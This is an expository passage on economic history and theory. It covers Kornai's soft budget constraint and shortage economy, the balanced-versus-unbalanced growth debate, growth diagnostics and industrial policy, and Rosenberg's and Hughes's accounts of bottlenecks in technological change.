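Managers in market economies also face late deliveries and like to expand. Kornai thought the difference lay in what happens when their firms lose money. A firm has a hard budget constraint if persistent losses lead to bankruptcy. It has a soft budget constraint if its managers expect someone else, usually the state, to cover the losses. The help can be a subsidy, a loan that nobody expects the firm to repay, a tax concession or a higher official price for its product. Kornai argues in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014) that a budget becomes soft when managers begin to count on rescue, and that one rescue alone does not make it soft.

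A firm that expects the state to cover its losses responds less to prices. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring in 70. A manager with a hard budget refuses it, because the firm would lose 30. A manager who expects the ministry to cover the loss has no financial reason to refuse, and gains a bigger factory. If the price of the machine rises to 150, the expected loss grows to 80, but the manager expects the ministry to cover that too. Kornai describes such a firm's demand as "almost insatiable".

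The effect is strongest for investment. Kornai believed that managers of socialist firms had an irresistible drive to expand, and he called the resulting demand for new plants "investment hunger". A manager might ask for 10 million to build a plant that will cost 18 million. Once the 10 million is spent, the ministry must either abandon the unfinished plant or pay another 8 million to complete it. It usually pays, so other managers have little reason to submit honest estimates.

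Starting too many plants at once also makes each one take longer to build. If a region has enough builders to finish four plants a year and starts four, each takes a year. If it starts eight and divides the builders equally, none is finished until the end of the second year. Until then, the unfinished plants tie up steel and cement but produce nothing.

### Why new capacity does not end the shortage

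Kornai compared the economy to a hydraulic system in which firms pump out any slack that appears. Suppose an economy can produce 100 units but its firms and households try to buy 110, so the planner expands capacity.

| Capacity | Shortage if orders stay at 110 | Shortage if orders always exceed capacity by 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 11 |
| 130 | 0 | 13 |

Leontief's input-output method, which takes final demand as given, resembles the middle column. Kornai's account resembles the last column, because firms' demand depends on what they think they can get. A planner may correctly identify steel as the bottleneck and build a steelworks, but ministries may meanwhile approve enough new projects to use all the extra steel. The technical calculation shows which input limits output today, and Kornai's theory gives a reason why some input will still limit it after the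 planner has acted. Kornai called this process "the reproduction of shortage", a phrase in the title of the Hungarian version of the 1979 paper.

The extra 10 percent in the example is arbitrary, and real shortages varied. *Economics of Shortage and Political Economy of Communism* (Vahabi, 1997) explains that Kornai regarded shortage as the normal state of a socialist economy, chronic in the medical sense. Each economy had a usual level of shortage, and the authorities reacted only when it went past a tolerance threshold. If people were used to waiting five years for a flat, for example, a government might send in more builders when the wait reached seven years and withdraw them once it was back to five, which would prevent a crisis but leave the queue in place.

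Some of this thinking goes back to *Rush versus Harmonic Growth* (1972), where Kornai criticised governments that pushed industrial investment as high as they could and put off housing, health care, transport and maintenance. After such neglect, a new factory may stand half empty because its workers have no flats nearby and no bus to bring them from elsewhere. Kornai recommended harmonic growth, in which industry and the neglected sectors advance together, even if industrial output rises more slowly for a time. (Hirschman, who saw shortages as a guide to investment, took a more favourable view of imbalance.) Investment hunger helps explain why governments found Kornai's advice hard to follow, since a minister who gave up a steelworks for the sake of balance would probably lose the resources to another ministry.

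### Do soft budgets cause the shortages?

Many economists accepted Kornai's description of the shortage economy but doubted his explanation. Gomulka (1985), in *Kornai's Soft Budget Constraint and the Shortage Phenomenon*, disputed the role Kornai gave to soft budgets. Shortages can arise without them. If the state sets the rent of a flat at a quarter of what tenants would pay, a queue will form even if every tenant has a strictly limited income. Low official prices are a simpler explanation than Kornai's, and they also explain why some officials might want shortages to continue, since people will pay bribes to get to the front of a queue.

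Kornai's theory implies a reply to this objection. A higher price shortens a queue only if it puts some buyers off, and it does not put off firms that expect the state to pay. The reply works well for machinery and building materials, but it is weaker for goods that only households buy, because Kornai held that socialist households had hard budgets.

His later examples also give some support to the price explanation. He wrote in 2012 that a shortage economy "necessarily appears" where state ownership dominates and services are free. But free services can produce queues whether or not a hospital has a soft budget. He also found soft budgets throughout the capitalist world, from Italian hospitals to Japanese banks, and none of these countries became a general shortage economy.

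The end of socialism in Eastern Europe is a further, though rough, test. Kornai recalls that Western advisers who arrived after the change of system soon realised that firms still had soft budgets. Yet the shortage economy ended, which Vahabi considers the main achievement of the transition. Governments freed prices, opened their borders to imports and allowed private business within a few years of one another, so freed prices alone cannot be credited with ending the shortages. Still, soft budgets were evidently not enough to sustain the shortages after these changes.

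Another group of critics blamed the planners. Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the soft budget constraint for the shortage phenomenon*, attributes by far the largest part of excess demand to the state's preference for fast growth. Suppose an economy can produce 100 units, households have the income to buy 75, and the plan assigns 35 to investment. Demand then exceeds output by 10 units, even if every firm has a hard budget. Bajt adds that planners are better at raising demand than production, since the workers who build a new plant spend their wages long before it makes anything. On his account, a government could end most shortages by planning less investment, but if Kornai was right, firms' requests would soon push investment up again.

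According to Vahabi, Kornai did not answer all his critics. In exchanges with two of them, Gomulka and K. A. Soós, he defended his main theses but changed the wording of some claims. He later adopted Gomulka's point that soft budgets make firms inefficient, and by 2012 he called them the main explanation for the low efficiency of the socialist system.

He also said that Western readers had misunderstood him. *Economics of Shortage* attributed soft budgets to the state's paternalism, its habit of looking after firms as a parent looks after children. Kornai thought the deeper cause was the Communist Party's monopoly of power, but he left the party out of the book so that a Hungarian publisher could print it legally. In *The Socialist System* (1992) he arranged the causes in five blocks, starting with the power of the party and its ideology. Soft budgets and paternalism are in the fourth block,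 and forced growth and chronic shortage are in the fifth. In this version the planners' appetite for growth and the soft budgets both originate in politics, which removes much of the conflict with Bajt. The account is also harder to test, because all the socialist economies had both Communist Party rule and shortages. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* also treats soft budgets as a consequence of something deeper, but emphasises what decision-makers can know without markets to learn from.

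### Were consumer goods always short?

Some economists questioned whether shortage was as general as Kornai claimed. Portes and Winter (1980), in *Disequilibrium Estimates for Consumption Goods Markets in Centrally Planned Economies*, examined total consumer spending in four planned economies. *Planning the Consumption Goods Market*, a later study of Poland from 1955 to 1980, summarises their model. One equation gives the amount that households want to buy and another gives the amount that planners supply. Actual sales are the smaller of the two:

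C = min(D, S)

An economist sees only C, and must estimate from incomes, savings and other data whether demand or supply set the limit in each year. Unlike Kornai's theory, the model allows that supply may have exceeded demand in some years. The results did not support the idea of permanent excess demand for consumer goods as a whole. Richard Portes later argued, in *The Theory and Measurement of Macroeconomic Disequilibrium in Centrally Planned Economies*, that such methods gave a more useful and nuanced picture than the usual talk of perpetual shortage economies.

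These estimates are good evidence against the claim that households always had more money than there were goods to buy, but weaker evidence about particular goods. Suppose the shops have 100 coats and 100 pairs of boots at the same price, and customers want 60 coats and 140 pairs of boots. Total supply equals total demand, but 40 customers cannot get boots and 40 coats are left over. If those customers settle for the coats, total sales also equal total supply, and the figures show a balanced market. Such forced substitution can hide the shortages that Kornai had in mind. Portes and a co-author later developed a model of China in which some markets could have shortages while others had slack.

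### Modelling the rescue

Kornai described soft budgets in words. Later economists asked why a state that would prefer to refuse rescues keeps granting them. The best-known answer is a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) presents it in a simple form.

Entrepreneurs bring projects to a bank. Fast projects take one unit of money and finish in one period. Slow projects take two units over two periods and are not worth starting, but the bank can tell them apart only after it has lent the first unit. A slow project then returns R with probability p, or nothing. The bank can raise p by supervising the entrepreneur more closely, at a cost c(p). If it finishes the project, its net return is

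pR − c(p) − 2

and if it stops after the first period, its net return is −1. Take R = 4 and c(p) = (8/3)p². The best level of supervision gives p = 0.75, so the bank expects to receive 3 and spends 1.5 on supervision. Its net return is −0.5. The bank regrets having started, but it still finishes the project, because it would lose twice as much by stopping. The entrepreneur gains from a finished project and suffers from an abandoned one. Knowing that the bank will pay, the entrepreneur applies for the loan.

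Now suppose that credit is decentralised, and the first bank has only one unit to lend. A second bank must supply the other, in return for a share s of whatever the project earns. The first bank keeps only the rest, so it supervises less, and p falls to 0.75(1 − s). The second bank cannot observe this supervision, but it can work out what to expect:

4s × 0.75(1 − s) = 3s(1 − s)

Even at the best share, one half, this comes to only 0.75, less than the one unit the second bank would have to lend. The second bank therefore refuses, and entrepreneurs with slow projects don't apply in the first place. Dividing the money between two banks makes rescue a bad investment, even though neither bank is stricter by nature than the central one.

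Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, show how politics strengthens the effect. Suppose that finishing a poorer project would take another unit of spending and bring in only 0.8 after supervision. A bank interested in profit would not finish it, but a government that valued the jobs at 0.3 would. In other models, the softness arises elsewhere in the system. In one by Segal, which Maskin also describes, the only producer of an essential good deliberately does not invest in cutting its costs. With the investment, the firm would earn 2. Without it, the firm loses 1, but the government would pay up to 8 to keep it open. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it ends up with 3, which is more than it would have earned by investing.

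None of these models explains why shops run out of goods. Qian (1994), in *A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies*, explains it through goods that both firms and households use. Suppose that a country has 100 tonnes of cement and that firms with bad projects want 60 tonnes at any price, because the state bank will refinance them. Households want 120 tonnes minus 10 tonnes for each unit of price. A free market clears at a price of 8, where households get 40 tonnes and the bad projects get the full 60. If the state fixes the price at 2, households want 100 tonnes, so total demand is 160 tonnes and there is a shortage. But if every buyer gets the same fraction of their order, households receive 62.5 tonnes and the bad projects only 37.5.

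A government that cares about households may therefore prefer queues to market prices. This partly reconciles Kornai with the critics who blamed shortages on low prices, because soft budgets give the state a reason to keep prices low. The argument holds only if sellers cannot tell firms from households. If they could, the state could ration cement to firms and let households buy the rest at a market price.

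Maskin and Xu conclude that ending central planning, or making state firms compete for customers, will not harden budgets if the centralised financial system remains. The models are less convincing about why a central lender cannot learn to refuse funding, which Maskin acknowledges they assume without explaining. A bank that abandoned a few half-built plants might gain a reputation for toughness, and managers with slow projects might then stop applying, even if the bank were still the only source of funding.

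## Balanced and unbalanced growth

Kornai's state factory never lacked buyers. Economists who advised poor market economies after 1945 worried that a new factory would have machines and willing workers but too few customers. Some favored balanced growth, in which governments would plan many industries at once so that each would find a market. Others preferred unbalanced growth, which meant starting with a few industries and using the resulting shortages to decide where to build next.

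### The shoe factory

The argument for balance began with a plan for one region. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) estimated that 20 to 25 million of the 100 to 110 million people in the countries between Germany, Russia and Italy had little or no useful work on the land.

Suppose that 20,000 of these people go to work in a large shoe factory. If the factory makes a profit of 10 percent and the workers spend all their wages on shoes, they buy 90 percent of its output. But if they spend, say, 5 percent of their wages on shoes, they buy only 4.5 percent of the output, and the factory has to take the rest of its customers from existing shoemakers. Now suppose that a million people go to work in a whole series of industries which together make most of what workers buy. The shoe workers then buy food and cloth, and the food and cloth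 workers buy shoes. Rosenstein-Rodan called such industries complementary, by which he meant that they create markets for each other. (Complements in production, with σ below one, are a different matter.)

Rosenstein-Rodan did not expect private investors to do this alone, because each investor ignores external economies, the benefits a project brings to other businesses. He took an example from the economist Allyn Young. A company plans an underground railway and finds that the fares won't cover a normal return. Another company buys the land along the route first, and the rise in land values makes the same railway worth building. Young doubted that this gain should count, since land loses value in the districts that people leave. Rosenstein-Rodan replied that farmland in Eastern Europe would not lose value when its surplus population left.

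Rosenstein-Rodan's solution was to plan all the new industry as if it were one huge firm, or trust. Half the capital would come from the region and half from creditor countries. The trust would also train workers, which private firms avoid because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. Training a million workers a year would cost more than £100 million, in a region with a total annual income of about £2,000 million. According to Alacevich (2019), economists credit Rosenstein-Rodan with the first full statement of the "big push" and of balanced growth, which soon became the standard view in development economics.

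Ragnar Nurkse gave the argument a more general form in 1953. In a poor country the market for any one product is small, so nobody has much reason to install a machine that makes a lot of it. Nurkse thought this difficulty would disappear, at least in principle, if investors put capital into many industries at roughly the same time. He wanted industries to grow at different rates, depending on demand. If incomes double and people buy 50 percent more grain but three times as much cloth, balanced growth means expanding cloth faster.

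### When industrialising together pays

The shoe-factory story does not explain how unprofitable factories could make each other profitable, given that each one's losses make its owners poorer. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny offered an answer in *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989). Peščanik's *Some Theory* describes increasing returns in industry as the centre of this line of theory. In the 1989 paper, these returns come from a fixed cost, which a factory can spread over more goods when it sells more.

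Suppose an economy has many industries, each with N workers and an equal share of consumers' spending. Craft workers make one unit each and earn a wage of 1. A factory needs F workers to operate, and each additional worker makes m units. It has to pay a wage of 1 + v to attract people from craft work, and it cannot charge more than 1 per unit because craft workers would undercut it. In this example, N = 100, F = 20, m = 2 and v = 0.5.

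| | Units sold per factory | Workers per factory | Wages paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One industry builds a factory | 100 | 70 | 105 | −5 |
| Every industry builds one | 160 | 100 | 150 | 10 |

The lone factory loses 5, but it pays its workers 35 more than they earned before, so total income rises by 30. The workers spend this money on all sorts of goods and very little of it returns to the factory. When every industry has a factory, the extra wages paid by each become sales for the rest. Industrialising together pays, and industrialising alone does not, when

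N(m − 1 − v) / (m(1 + v)) < F < N(m − 1 − v) / m

In the example, F must lie between 16.7 and 25. Below that range factories appear without a plan, and above it they lose money even if every industry takes part. If the wage premium v is zero, the two limits coincide, because a factory that loses money then takes more out of total income than it adds. This version of the argument therefore depends on the premium. Rosenstein-Rodan had given reasons for one: factory workers need more food than idle peasants, someone has to carry that food to the towns, and the workers have to pay for housing. But if the premium only covers these costs, the real gain is the profit of 10, although measured income rises by 60.

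Foreign trade weakens the case for balanced growth, because a factory that can export does not depend on workers at neighbouring factories to buy its goods. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted some exports to pay for the foreign capital, but he also wanted to disturb world markets as little as possible. The model applies better to goods that are costly to ship, or to countries shut out of foreign markets by tariffs, than to an exporter of cheap shirts.

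### Decisions as the scarce resource

Albert Hirschman, the best-known critic of balanced growth, went to Colombia in 1952 to advise its new planning council. The World Bank had recommended him and expected an ambitious plan with targets for savings, investment and foreign aid. Hirschman recalls in *A Dissenter's Confession* that no Colombian had any idea how to draw up such a plan, although it was supposedly crucial to the country's development. He preferred to look for things that already worked.

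Hirschman's *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) argued that poor countries had more savings, skills and potential managers than they were using. They lacked the ability to make investment decisions, which meant seeing that a project was worth doing and bringing together the people and money for it. Gualerzi (2015), in *Albert Hirschman*, explains that Hirschman therefore located the obstacle in the process of combining resources rather than in the lack of any single resource.

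A visible shortage makes it easier to choose the next investment. An official choosing among roads, schools and power stations would otherwise need some picture of the economy in ten years' time, but when the power fails every afternoon and factory owners are complaining, the next project is fairly obvious. Hirschman described development as a chain of disequilibria, in which each investment leaves an imbalance that the next one responds to. For example, a cotton mill opens and creates a shortage of dye, which raises the price until somebody builds a dye works. To be efficient, the works has to produce more dye than the mill requires, and the cheap surplus attracts a carpet maker, who needs wool. A planner who removed every imbalance in advance would also remove the shortages and surpluses that show investors what to build next.

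Hirschman found a similar pressure in Colombian transport. The country ran its airlines better than its highways, and he thought this was because a badly maintained aircraft crashes while a badly maintained road only gets worse. He concluded that a poor country might do better at demanding tasks with little tolerance for error than at simple ones that people can do badly for years.

Hirschman used the same reasoning to compare two orders of investment. Suppose a town's factories use 40 megawatts of electricity. The government could build a 100-megawatt power station and hope that cheap power attracts new factories. Or it could let factories open until they need 60 megawatts, then build the station when their owners demand it. Hirschman thought that either sequence could work, but that the second was safer where initiative was weak, because a shortage puts pressure on somebody to make the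 next investment, while spare capacity only permits it. The drawback is that factories have too little power until the station is built.

Rosenstein-Rodan was also sceptical of building infrastructure first, though he did not want a shortage of it. Eastern Europe already had a fair number of railways, and he thought planners needed an idea of future industry to know where to build more. He accepted that infrastructure might be the best start for China and parts of Latin America, where transport was an obvious obstacle.

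Paul Streeten, a British economist, defended unbalanced growth independently of Hirschman in a 1959 article. Hirschman recalls that it might have appeared before his own book if a printers' strike had not delayed it. Streeten defined balanced growth as investing in several industries at once, in line with what consumers want and what the industries need from each other. He argued against it largely because factories and equipment come in large units. If a country can invest 10 million a year and an efficient factory in each of five industries costs 10 million, it can build five small, inefficient factories now or one efficient factory a year. Building one a year leaves supply and demand mismatched for years, but it uses the money better. This argument applies even to a country with excellent planners, because it does not assume that decision-making is scarce.

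### Linkages

If one investment is supposed to provoke others, a government should start with the industries that provoke the most. Hirschman called this pressure a linkage. A backward linkage is an industry's demand for inputs that somebody nearby could make, such as a brewery's demand for bottles. A forward linkage runs to the users of its product, as when a new steelworks makes it easier to start a nail factory. He measured the total effect by adding up the new industries that might follow, each weighted by its probability:

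total linkage effect = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + x₃p₃ + …

Here x₁ is the output of the first possible new industry and p₁ is the chance that somebody will start it. The chance depends on scale. If the smallest efficient glassworks makes 10 million bottles a year, a brewery that uses 8 million will probably go on importing its bottles. When a soft-drinks plant that uses 4 million opens nearby, their combined demand makes a glassworks worth building. Hirschman saw imports as useful because local investors can tell from rising imports how large the market already is.

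An input-output table like Leontief's shows who buys from whom, so it seemed to offer a way of ranking industries. Iron and steel came first in Hirschman's ranking, and he suggested that poor countries which wanted a steelworks might not be as foolish or vain as their critics assumed. But such a table contains nothing like p₁. Even if steelmaking uses a great deal of coal in every country that has tried it, a new steelworks may import all of its coal. Hirschman later admitted that economists had found linkages much harder to use for planning than for writing economic history. He did point to one extensive study, by the International Labour Organization's employment programme for Latin America. It found that in the region's more industrial countries, investment in large, capital-intensive industry created as many jobs as investment in small-scale industry, once jobs created through linkages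 were included.

### What each side could answer

Hirschman's main objection to balanced growth was that poor countries lacked the ability to plan and run dozens of new industries at once. A country that could do so would not, by his definition, be underdeveloped. This is a serious problem for a government acting alone, but less so for Rosenstein-Rodan's trust, because creditor countries were to sit on its board and its first task was training. But imported planners have weaknesses too, and Hirschman had seen foreign experts in Bogotá who were confident of their technique and knew little about the country.

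The Canadian-born economist Lauchlin Currie, another adviser in Colombia, turned the objection against Hirschman in a chapter he wrote in 1970, which Sandilands reprints in full in *Albert Hirschman, Lauchlin Currie, 'linkages' theory, and Paul Rosenstein Rodan's 'Big Push'*. If Colombia had too few capable people for a balanced programme, Currie asked, who would carry out all the projects that the linkages were supposed to call forth? Hirschman can partly answer this. A shortage makes decisions easier, because noticing a power cut takes less foresight than predicting one, but building the power station still requires the same engineers.

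Currie also thought losses would discourage investors. He compared unbalanced growth to the progress of a drunk who lurches from side to side. He and Sandilands, his research assistant and later his biographer, were thinking of an integrated steel mill in a poor and remote part of Colombia. The government approved the mill in 1950 against the advice of Currie and the World Bank. Hirschman supported it because of its linkages. But the local iron ore was poor, mining and transport were expensive, and the government banned cheaper and better steel from Venezuela. Firms that used steel paid the higher cost for decades, so the forward linkage hurt them. According to Sandilands, the country still imports half its steel. He also reports that the historian Michele Alacevich judged the project more kindly, because the industry eventually grew more gradually than its planners first intended. Even so,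 the case shows that ranking investments by their linkages can mislead if the ranking leaves out cost and the size of the market.

Shortages can also harm the wider economy. A shortage of cement raises its price, which is the signal Hirschman wanted, but if new kilns take five years to build, construction firms pass on the higher price and inflation spreads. If the country imports the cement instead, it may run short of foreign currency for machinery. If it waits, half-built factories stand idle. Hirschman accepted much of this. In his memoir he writes that a strategy of imbalance "can be overdone, with dire consequences", and that nobody can specify the right dose in advance. He also thought the strategy was difficult to use on purpose, because once people expect it, they adjust their behaviour and neutralise much of its effect.

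The socialist economies, which had visible shortages for decades, are a harder test of Hirschman's mechanism than Colombia. Everyone could see from a missing part what to make next, but a Hungarian manager could not start a firm to make it and keep the profit. The mechanism therefore requires someone who has both the freedom and a reason to respond to a shortage.

Currie considered the dispute "a completely false issue". No government could make every activity grow in perfect step, and in his view no prominent economist had proposed it. Rosenstein-Rodan had suggested an emergency programme for one region after a war, Nurkse had explained why investors in small markets hold back, and Hirschman had merged the two into a doctrine to attack it. Currie is right that they were partly answering different questions, such as how large an effort a country needs to escape poverty and in what order it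 should invest. A government could make a very large effort and still build its factories one after another. But Rosenstein-Rodan did write that a single body should plan all the new industry, and Hirschman had good reason to doubt that any such body would know enough. Tibor Scitovsky, whom Hirschman had placed among the advocates of balance, later described the difference as one of method, according to Gualerzi. Both sides wanted output to match demand eventually, but Hirschman thought a poor country could get there only through a sequence of imbalances.

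### Growth diagnostics

Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco returned to the question of sequence in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005). Reformers at the time often gave poor countries long lists of things to fix. Few governments can fix everything at once, and a reform in the wrong place may achieve nothing, so *Growth Diagnostics* proposed looking first for the binding constraint. The aim was to find the shortage that already mattered most, whereas Hirschman had wanted to create shortages.

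Their method starts from private investment, which in their model grows with the gap

r(1 − t) − i

where r is the return on a typical project, t is the share of it that the investor expects to lose to taxes, corruption or expropriation, and i is the cost of finance. If investment is low, the economist asks whether finance is too expensive or the private return too low. Expensive finance may come from low savings, poor access to foreign loans or bad banks. A low private return may mean that projects lack something they need, such as roads or skilled workers, or that investors can't keep what they earn. It may also mean that nobody has yet found out what the country could profitably make, or that several investors would have to move together, as in the big push.

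Prices help to identify which constraint is limiting growth. A country with few graduates may not be short of them, and if its graduates earn little more than other workers, more universities will probably not raise growth much. An economist can also look at what happened when a constraint loosened in the past and at how firms get around it.

Brazil is one of the main examples in "Growth Diagnostics". Its firms paid very high interest rates and still wanted to borrow, and investment tended to rise when foreign money became easier to obtain. The paper concludes that Brazil had more good projects than it could finance. A better business climate would have created more projects competing for the same savings. El Salvador had cheap credit and had carried out many of the standard reforms, yet its firms invested little, so the paper looks for the problem in low returns and a lack of new products.

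Constraints are hardest to diagnose when they have no price, as with weak courts or the fear that a future government will seize a factory. Interest rates and wages, by contrast, are easy to observe. The same symptom can also have several causes. Avinash Dixit, an economist at Princeton, proposed in 2007 that economists use a Bayesian approach, updating the probabilities of several explanations with each piece of evidence. An economist who follows a decision tree commits to one branch early and may never return to the others.

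A test that looks for the largest response to a small reform can also fail in a country caught in a big-push trap. With F = 20 in the earlier model, lowering F to 19 would change nothing, because a lone factory would still lose money. The test would miss that a coordinated investment would be profitable. Even a correct diagnosis goes out of date, because once Brazil had enough savings, for example, its government would have had to look for the next constraint.

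### Evidence from targeted industries

South Korea provides one of the best modern tests of whether a government can choose the right industries and promote them. In 1973 President Park Chung-hee began a drive for heavy industry, partly because he feared that the United States would withdraw its troops and leave the country to make its own weapons. The government directed cheap credit and other help to steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

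Nathan Lane, in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with other Korean manufacturing before, during and after the drive, using data from 1967 to 1986. If the policy had no effect, the two groups should have kept developing in parallel. Instead, the targeted industries expanded faster and became more competitive abroad, and the gains lasted after the support ended. Using input-output tables, Lane also found that industries that bought heavily from the targeted ones benefited, a forward linkage that Colombian steel users did not get.

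This is much stronger evidence than a single steelworks, but it compares some Korean industries with others. If cheap credit for shipyards left less for textile firms, part of the difference came from the harm to textiles, so the comparison cannot show how much richer the drive made the country as a whole. It also does not settle the argument about balance, because Korea supported several related industries at once and sold much of their output abroad. It did not need a home market for everything or a long wait for shortages to prompt investment in the next plant.

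Ernest Liu, in *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* (2019), asked which industries a government should support if it wants to raise total output. Suppose a car maker has to borrow to buy steel, the steelworks has to borrow to buy coke, and a bad banking system adds 25 percent to the cost of each purchase. If both firms spend fixed shares of their revenue on inputs, the steelworks receives 80 percent of what it would have received with good banks, and the coke maker receives 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent. The distortions accumulate backwards along the chain, so industries far upstream tend to be furthest below their efficient size, and subsidizing them raises total output the most.

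Liu turned this into a score for each industry. To a first approximation, subsidies raise total output when they go disproportionately to industries with high scores, while an equal subsidy for every industry does not raise it. He found that the scores predicted which sectors South Korea supported in the 1970s and China more recently. This is indirect evidence that the policies helped, because the estimated gain comes from the model and Liu did not observe either country without its policy.

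Liu's result supports Hirschman's interest in suppliers and users, and also much of Currie's complaint about the steel mill. In a network without market failures, every industry has the same score, and steel deserves no subsidy however many industries it buys from or sells to. A government therefore has to know where credit or contracts work badly as well as how industries are linked, and a poor country may find those failures harder to measure than purchases between industries.

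## Bottlenecks as a guide to invention

Hirschman thought a visible shortage made it easier to choose the next investment. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg applied a similar idea to invention in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). He argued that when one part of a machine or process improves, the parts around it begin to hold it back, and engineers work on those next.

### Why high costs are a poor guide

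John Hicks wrote in 1932 that when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, people look for inventions that save labour. Later economists, including W. E. G. Salter, objected that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which cost falls. Suppose higher wages raise a mill's costs from 100 to 110 a day. If one invention would save 10 a day in wages and another would save 10 in coal, the owner has no reason to prefer the first, even though wages caused the increase.

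Rosenberg thought this left economists with very little to say about what firms invent. Firms always want lower costs, so that desire cannot explain why they work on one problem this year and another ten years later. He looked for the explanation in the technology they already used. Most firms need results soon and have to keep their existing plant, so they work on whatever restricts it most. Car makers who fitted faster engines soon needed better brakes, and anyone who connects an excellent amplifier to a poor loudspeaker can hear that the loudspeaker needs replacing.

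Rosenberg used the term "focusing devices" for circumstances that direct attention to one problem. Besides imbalances between components, he included strikes and sudden losses of supply. When boilermakers in Manchester went on strike, their employer, William Fairbairn, developed a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets with it in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed by hand in twelve. During the First World War, a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, and German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen from the air. An inventor replacing a lost supply also knows that buyers exist, because they were buying the missing product until recently.

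### From cutting steel to lathes

Rosenberg's most detailed example is the lathe, which shapes metal by turning it against a cutting tool. Until about 1900, lathes could make heavy cuts in hard metal at only 18 to 22 feet a minute, because the tools were made of a steel that softened at around 350°F and faster cutting would have overheated them. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel, which stayed hard up to about 1,100°F. These tools cut at 80 to 100 feet a minute.

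Existing lathes could neither drive the work that fast nor withstand the strain. If an old tool cuts at 20 feet a minute and the lathe's frame and gears can stand only 40, a new tool capable of 90 raises the speed only to 40, and a still better tool adds nothing. A stronger lathe would more than double the speed again. Over the next ten years, manufacturers redesigned almost the whole machine. They made the beds heavier and the feed mechanisms stronger, and on the largest lathes they replaced the legs by extending the bed to the floor. They also replaced the cone pulley, a crude way of changing speed, with gears the operator could shift with a lever.

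The gears were useful well beyond the problem they were designed to solve. Rosenberg saw this often, and concluded that a discovery need not be proportional to the imbalance that prompted it. The limit could also move back to the tool. The engineer A. L. De Leeuw found that the rotating cutters on milling machines failed long before the machines reached full power. His employer, the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, designed a new cutter that removed 50 percent more metal per horsepower.

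The lathe supports Rosenberg's argument well because the later inventions followed the first quickly and had little value without it. His argument explains the redesign of the lathe better than it explains high-speed steel, which he does not trace to any earlier imbalance. Some of his other cases involve less invention than they seem to. In the early 1890s, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a fast forming tool, and ordinary drills could not bore the inside as quickly. This imbalance led them to look for a better drill, and they adopted an oil-cooled one that gunmakers already used for barrels.

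### Reverse salients and critical problems

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, used the term "reverse salient" for a component that lags and holds back a whole technical system. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the phrase to a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where a German advance had pushed back part of the French line. He found "bottleneck" too rigid and simple. A technology advances unevenly along a broad front, and an engineer who examines one component in isolation cannot tell that it has fallen behind.

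Before engineers can act on a reverse salient, someone has to restate it as what Hughes called a critical problem, one that an inventor might solve. Thomas Edison, for example, wanted to light whole districts from central power stations, but the copper wires were very expensive. This could be restated as a problem about lamps, because a lamp with higher resistance draws less current for the same power. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes, while one with a resistance of 100 ohms draws only 1. The power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so for the same loss the second lamp needs wires with a hundredth of the copper. Edison's critical problem was therefore to find a high-resistance filament that would not burn out quickly. In the interview, Hughes named the filament's lack of durability as the reverse salient of the lighting system.

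Hughes used the terms "critical problem" and "reverse salient" inconsistently. Shields (2007) points out in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* that Hughes wrote of critical problems in a 1971 biography of the inventor Elmer Sperry, introduced reverse salients in 1976, and then treated the two as the same thing. Shields proposes using "critical problem" for technical difficulties and "reverse salient" for larger obstacles, which may also involve money, law or local politics. The distinction is useful because engineers may solve the technical problem they have defined without removing the larger obstacle.

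### When the old system cannot solve it

A better filament still left Edison with a limited range. His system supplied direct current at 110 volts, partly for safety and partly because his lamps became unsteady at higher voltages. If the percentage of power lost on the way stays the same, the copper needed to deliver power P over a distance d at voltage V is proportional to

P × d² / V²

Sending power twice as far takes four times the copper, because the wires must be twice as long and have twice the cross-section. Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current needed for the same power to a tenth, so the wires need a hundredth of the copper.

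Edison first tried to solve the problem with direct current. His three-wire system put 220 volts between the two outer wires and kept each lamp at 110 volts by connecting it to a third wire in the middle. Doubling the voltage allowed each wire to have a quarter of its former cross-section, so the three wires together contained three-eighths of the copper in the original two. But by the formula above, the same amount of copper could reach only about 63 percent farther. Many customers avoided the problem by installing their own generators. By 1886 Edison's company had built 702 of these isolated plants and only 58 central stations.

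Alternating current removed the limit. A transformer can raise its voltage at the power station and lower it near the customer, so the wires carry little current and the lamps still receive a safe voltage. Engineers had no way to change direct current's voltage as cheaply. Hughes, whose *Networks of Power* (1983) is a history of electrification, distinguished conservative inventions, which correct a lagging component and preserve the system, from radical ones, which start a new system. The three-wire system was a conservative invention, while alternating current was a radical one that competed with the system whose weakness it overcame. Shields therefore doubts Hughes's claim that solving a reverse salient adds momentum to a system, since the solution may give the momentum to a rival.

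The new system soon had reverse salients of its own. As engineers raised the voltage to send power further, more power escaped between the lines. Three engineers, at Westinghouse, General Electric and Cornell, worked on this independently and eventually solved it. Direct current also returned once engineers had built converters to change alternating current into high-voltage direct current and back. In 2007, IEEE Power & Energy Magazine described high-voltage direct current as widely recognised for its advantages in carrying bulk power over long distances. Edison's engineers had been unable to solve the problem of long-distance transmission with the equipment of the 1880s, but it could be solved with direct current.

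### When research favours the scarce input

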